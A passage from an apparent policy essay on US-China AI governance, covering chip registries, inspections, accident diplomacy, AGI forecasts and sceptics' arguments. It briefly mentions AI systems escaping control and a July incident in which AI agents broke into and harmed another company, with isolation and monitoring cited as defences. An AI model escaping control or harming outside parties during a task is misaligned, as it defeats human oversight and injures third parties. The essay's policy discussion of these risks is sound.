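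Chips made in China for Chinese customers are especially hard for American officials to trace. If nobody keeps an honest count of these chips now, inspectors may not be able to reconstruct one later.

Marsh would therefore start with a deal that sets no limits. Each country would tell the other about its AI progress and let the other check its large data centres. If both later wanted a limit, they would already have some of the means to enforce it.

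There is also a case for delaying checks on what chips are doing, because many of the devices for this are still too easy for a state to defeat and better ones may take years. But inspectors can count chips without those devices, so Washington could start counting now and leave the other checks until the technology improves.

### What a serious accident might change

A disaster could make a deal easier by convincing both governments that the danger is real. After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, countries took only five months to adopt a convention requiring governments to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them. They could move so fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the subject the year before.

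An AI accident might create a similar opening, and it might not last long. Officials would be better able to use it if they already had a draft agreement, a working definition of an incident and people who had dealt with their Chinese counterparts. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, proposes that the two governments define in advance what kind of "genuine security threat" should lead them to slow AI development.

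But an incident can also wreck diplomacy. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later. An escaped AI that looked like an attack could derail talks in the same way. Even if both governments agreed that it was an accident, each might conclude that only the other's laboratories were careless. It would be reckless to put off the work in the hope that a disaster will prompt cooperation, since the first serious one might be too large to recover from.

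### If AGI is two years away, or twenty

Which steps come first depends partly on how soon AGI might arrive. The AI Futures Project expects it fairly soon. In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent around the end of that year, though some of the scenario's writers expected events to move more slowly.

In an April 2026 update, the group's Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, doubles every four to four and a half months. At that rate, it would take AI about 13 to 15 months to go from tasks that take two working days to tasks that take 20. Nobody knows whether the trend will last, or whether AI that can complete long tasks in a test can also do a whole job.

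The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). In its June 2026 update, the panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert expects this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

These forecasts are closer than they look. The institute counts an AI system as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could escape control, or do most AI research, long before meeting that standard. A median of 2050 also leaves a real chance of a much earlier date, and the institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

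If AGI may be two years away, Washington should put the quick measures first: hiring experts, defining what counts as an AI incident, limiting copies of the best models' weights and practising shutting systems down. It should also start work that takes five years, but it could not rely on that work being finished in time. There might be time only for an informal understanding with Beijing.

If AGI is 20 years away, the government has time to test verification equipment before writing a treaty that relies on it, let technical experts build trust, and train many more safety researchers. Expensive protection against foreign states is less urgent, but it still has some value because China has reason to steal today's models too. Strict limits on computing power would be hard to justify so early.

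A chip registry should come early in either case, because it is cheap, takes about a year, and becomes a bigger job as the number of chips grows. Hiring should also come early, because someone has to notice if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

### Steps that the sceptics could accept

Some researchers think neither forecast is the right place to start. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They accept that AI methods may improve quickly but expect the largest effects to take decades, because businesses, hospitals and armies adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

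Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that a very capable system must end up in charge. People can restrict what a system may do, monitor it and audit its work, even if they cannot make its goals perfect. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, and worry that governments will try to prevent it by confining powerful AI to a few companies, which would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those companies failed.

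The July break-in supports both sides of this argument. The agents harmed another company before anyone had adopted them, so slow adoption does not provide complete protection. But better isolation, monitoring and attention to alarms would probably have stopped them, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour these ordinary precautions.

The sceptics also favour resilience and better evidence about what AI is doing, so they could accept more technical staff in government, a duty to report incidents, and stronger defences for power grids and hospitals. Frelinger and Mueller recommend resilience whatever course AGI takes, so the case for it does not depend on whose forecast is right. A congressional committee might win over the sceptics if it studied AI in general and not only AGI. They would object to a ban on publishing model weights, but should not much mind a company guarding its own.

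Other sceptics take the danger seriously but think talking to Beijing is a waste of time. On 8 September, according to the Center for American Progress, Bessent said of a pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He has since led the talks with China, so he evidently doubts a pause, not every kind of agreement. Stronger sceptics can point to the 2015 promise on hacking, which did not last, and to the calls China refused to take in a crisis. They also fear a weak agreement would make Americans complacent.

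AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that the United States can both compete and cooperate with China. China will build advanced AI even if it stays behind, so American strength alone cannot prevent a Chinese accident. The essay also suggests that Trump's taste for deals may create openings. These points make a reasonable case for a few narrow talks, but they do not show that China would keep a broader agreement.

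Someone who expects nothing from Beijing can still support better security for model weights, more resilient infrastructure and more experts in government. An incident channel costs little, and the United States can publish safety protocols for anyone to use without negotiating. Even a chip registry should appeal to people who never expect a treaty, because American officials need to know where the chips are to catch smugglers.
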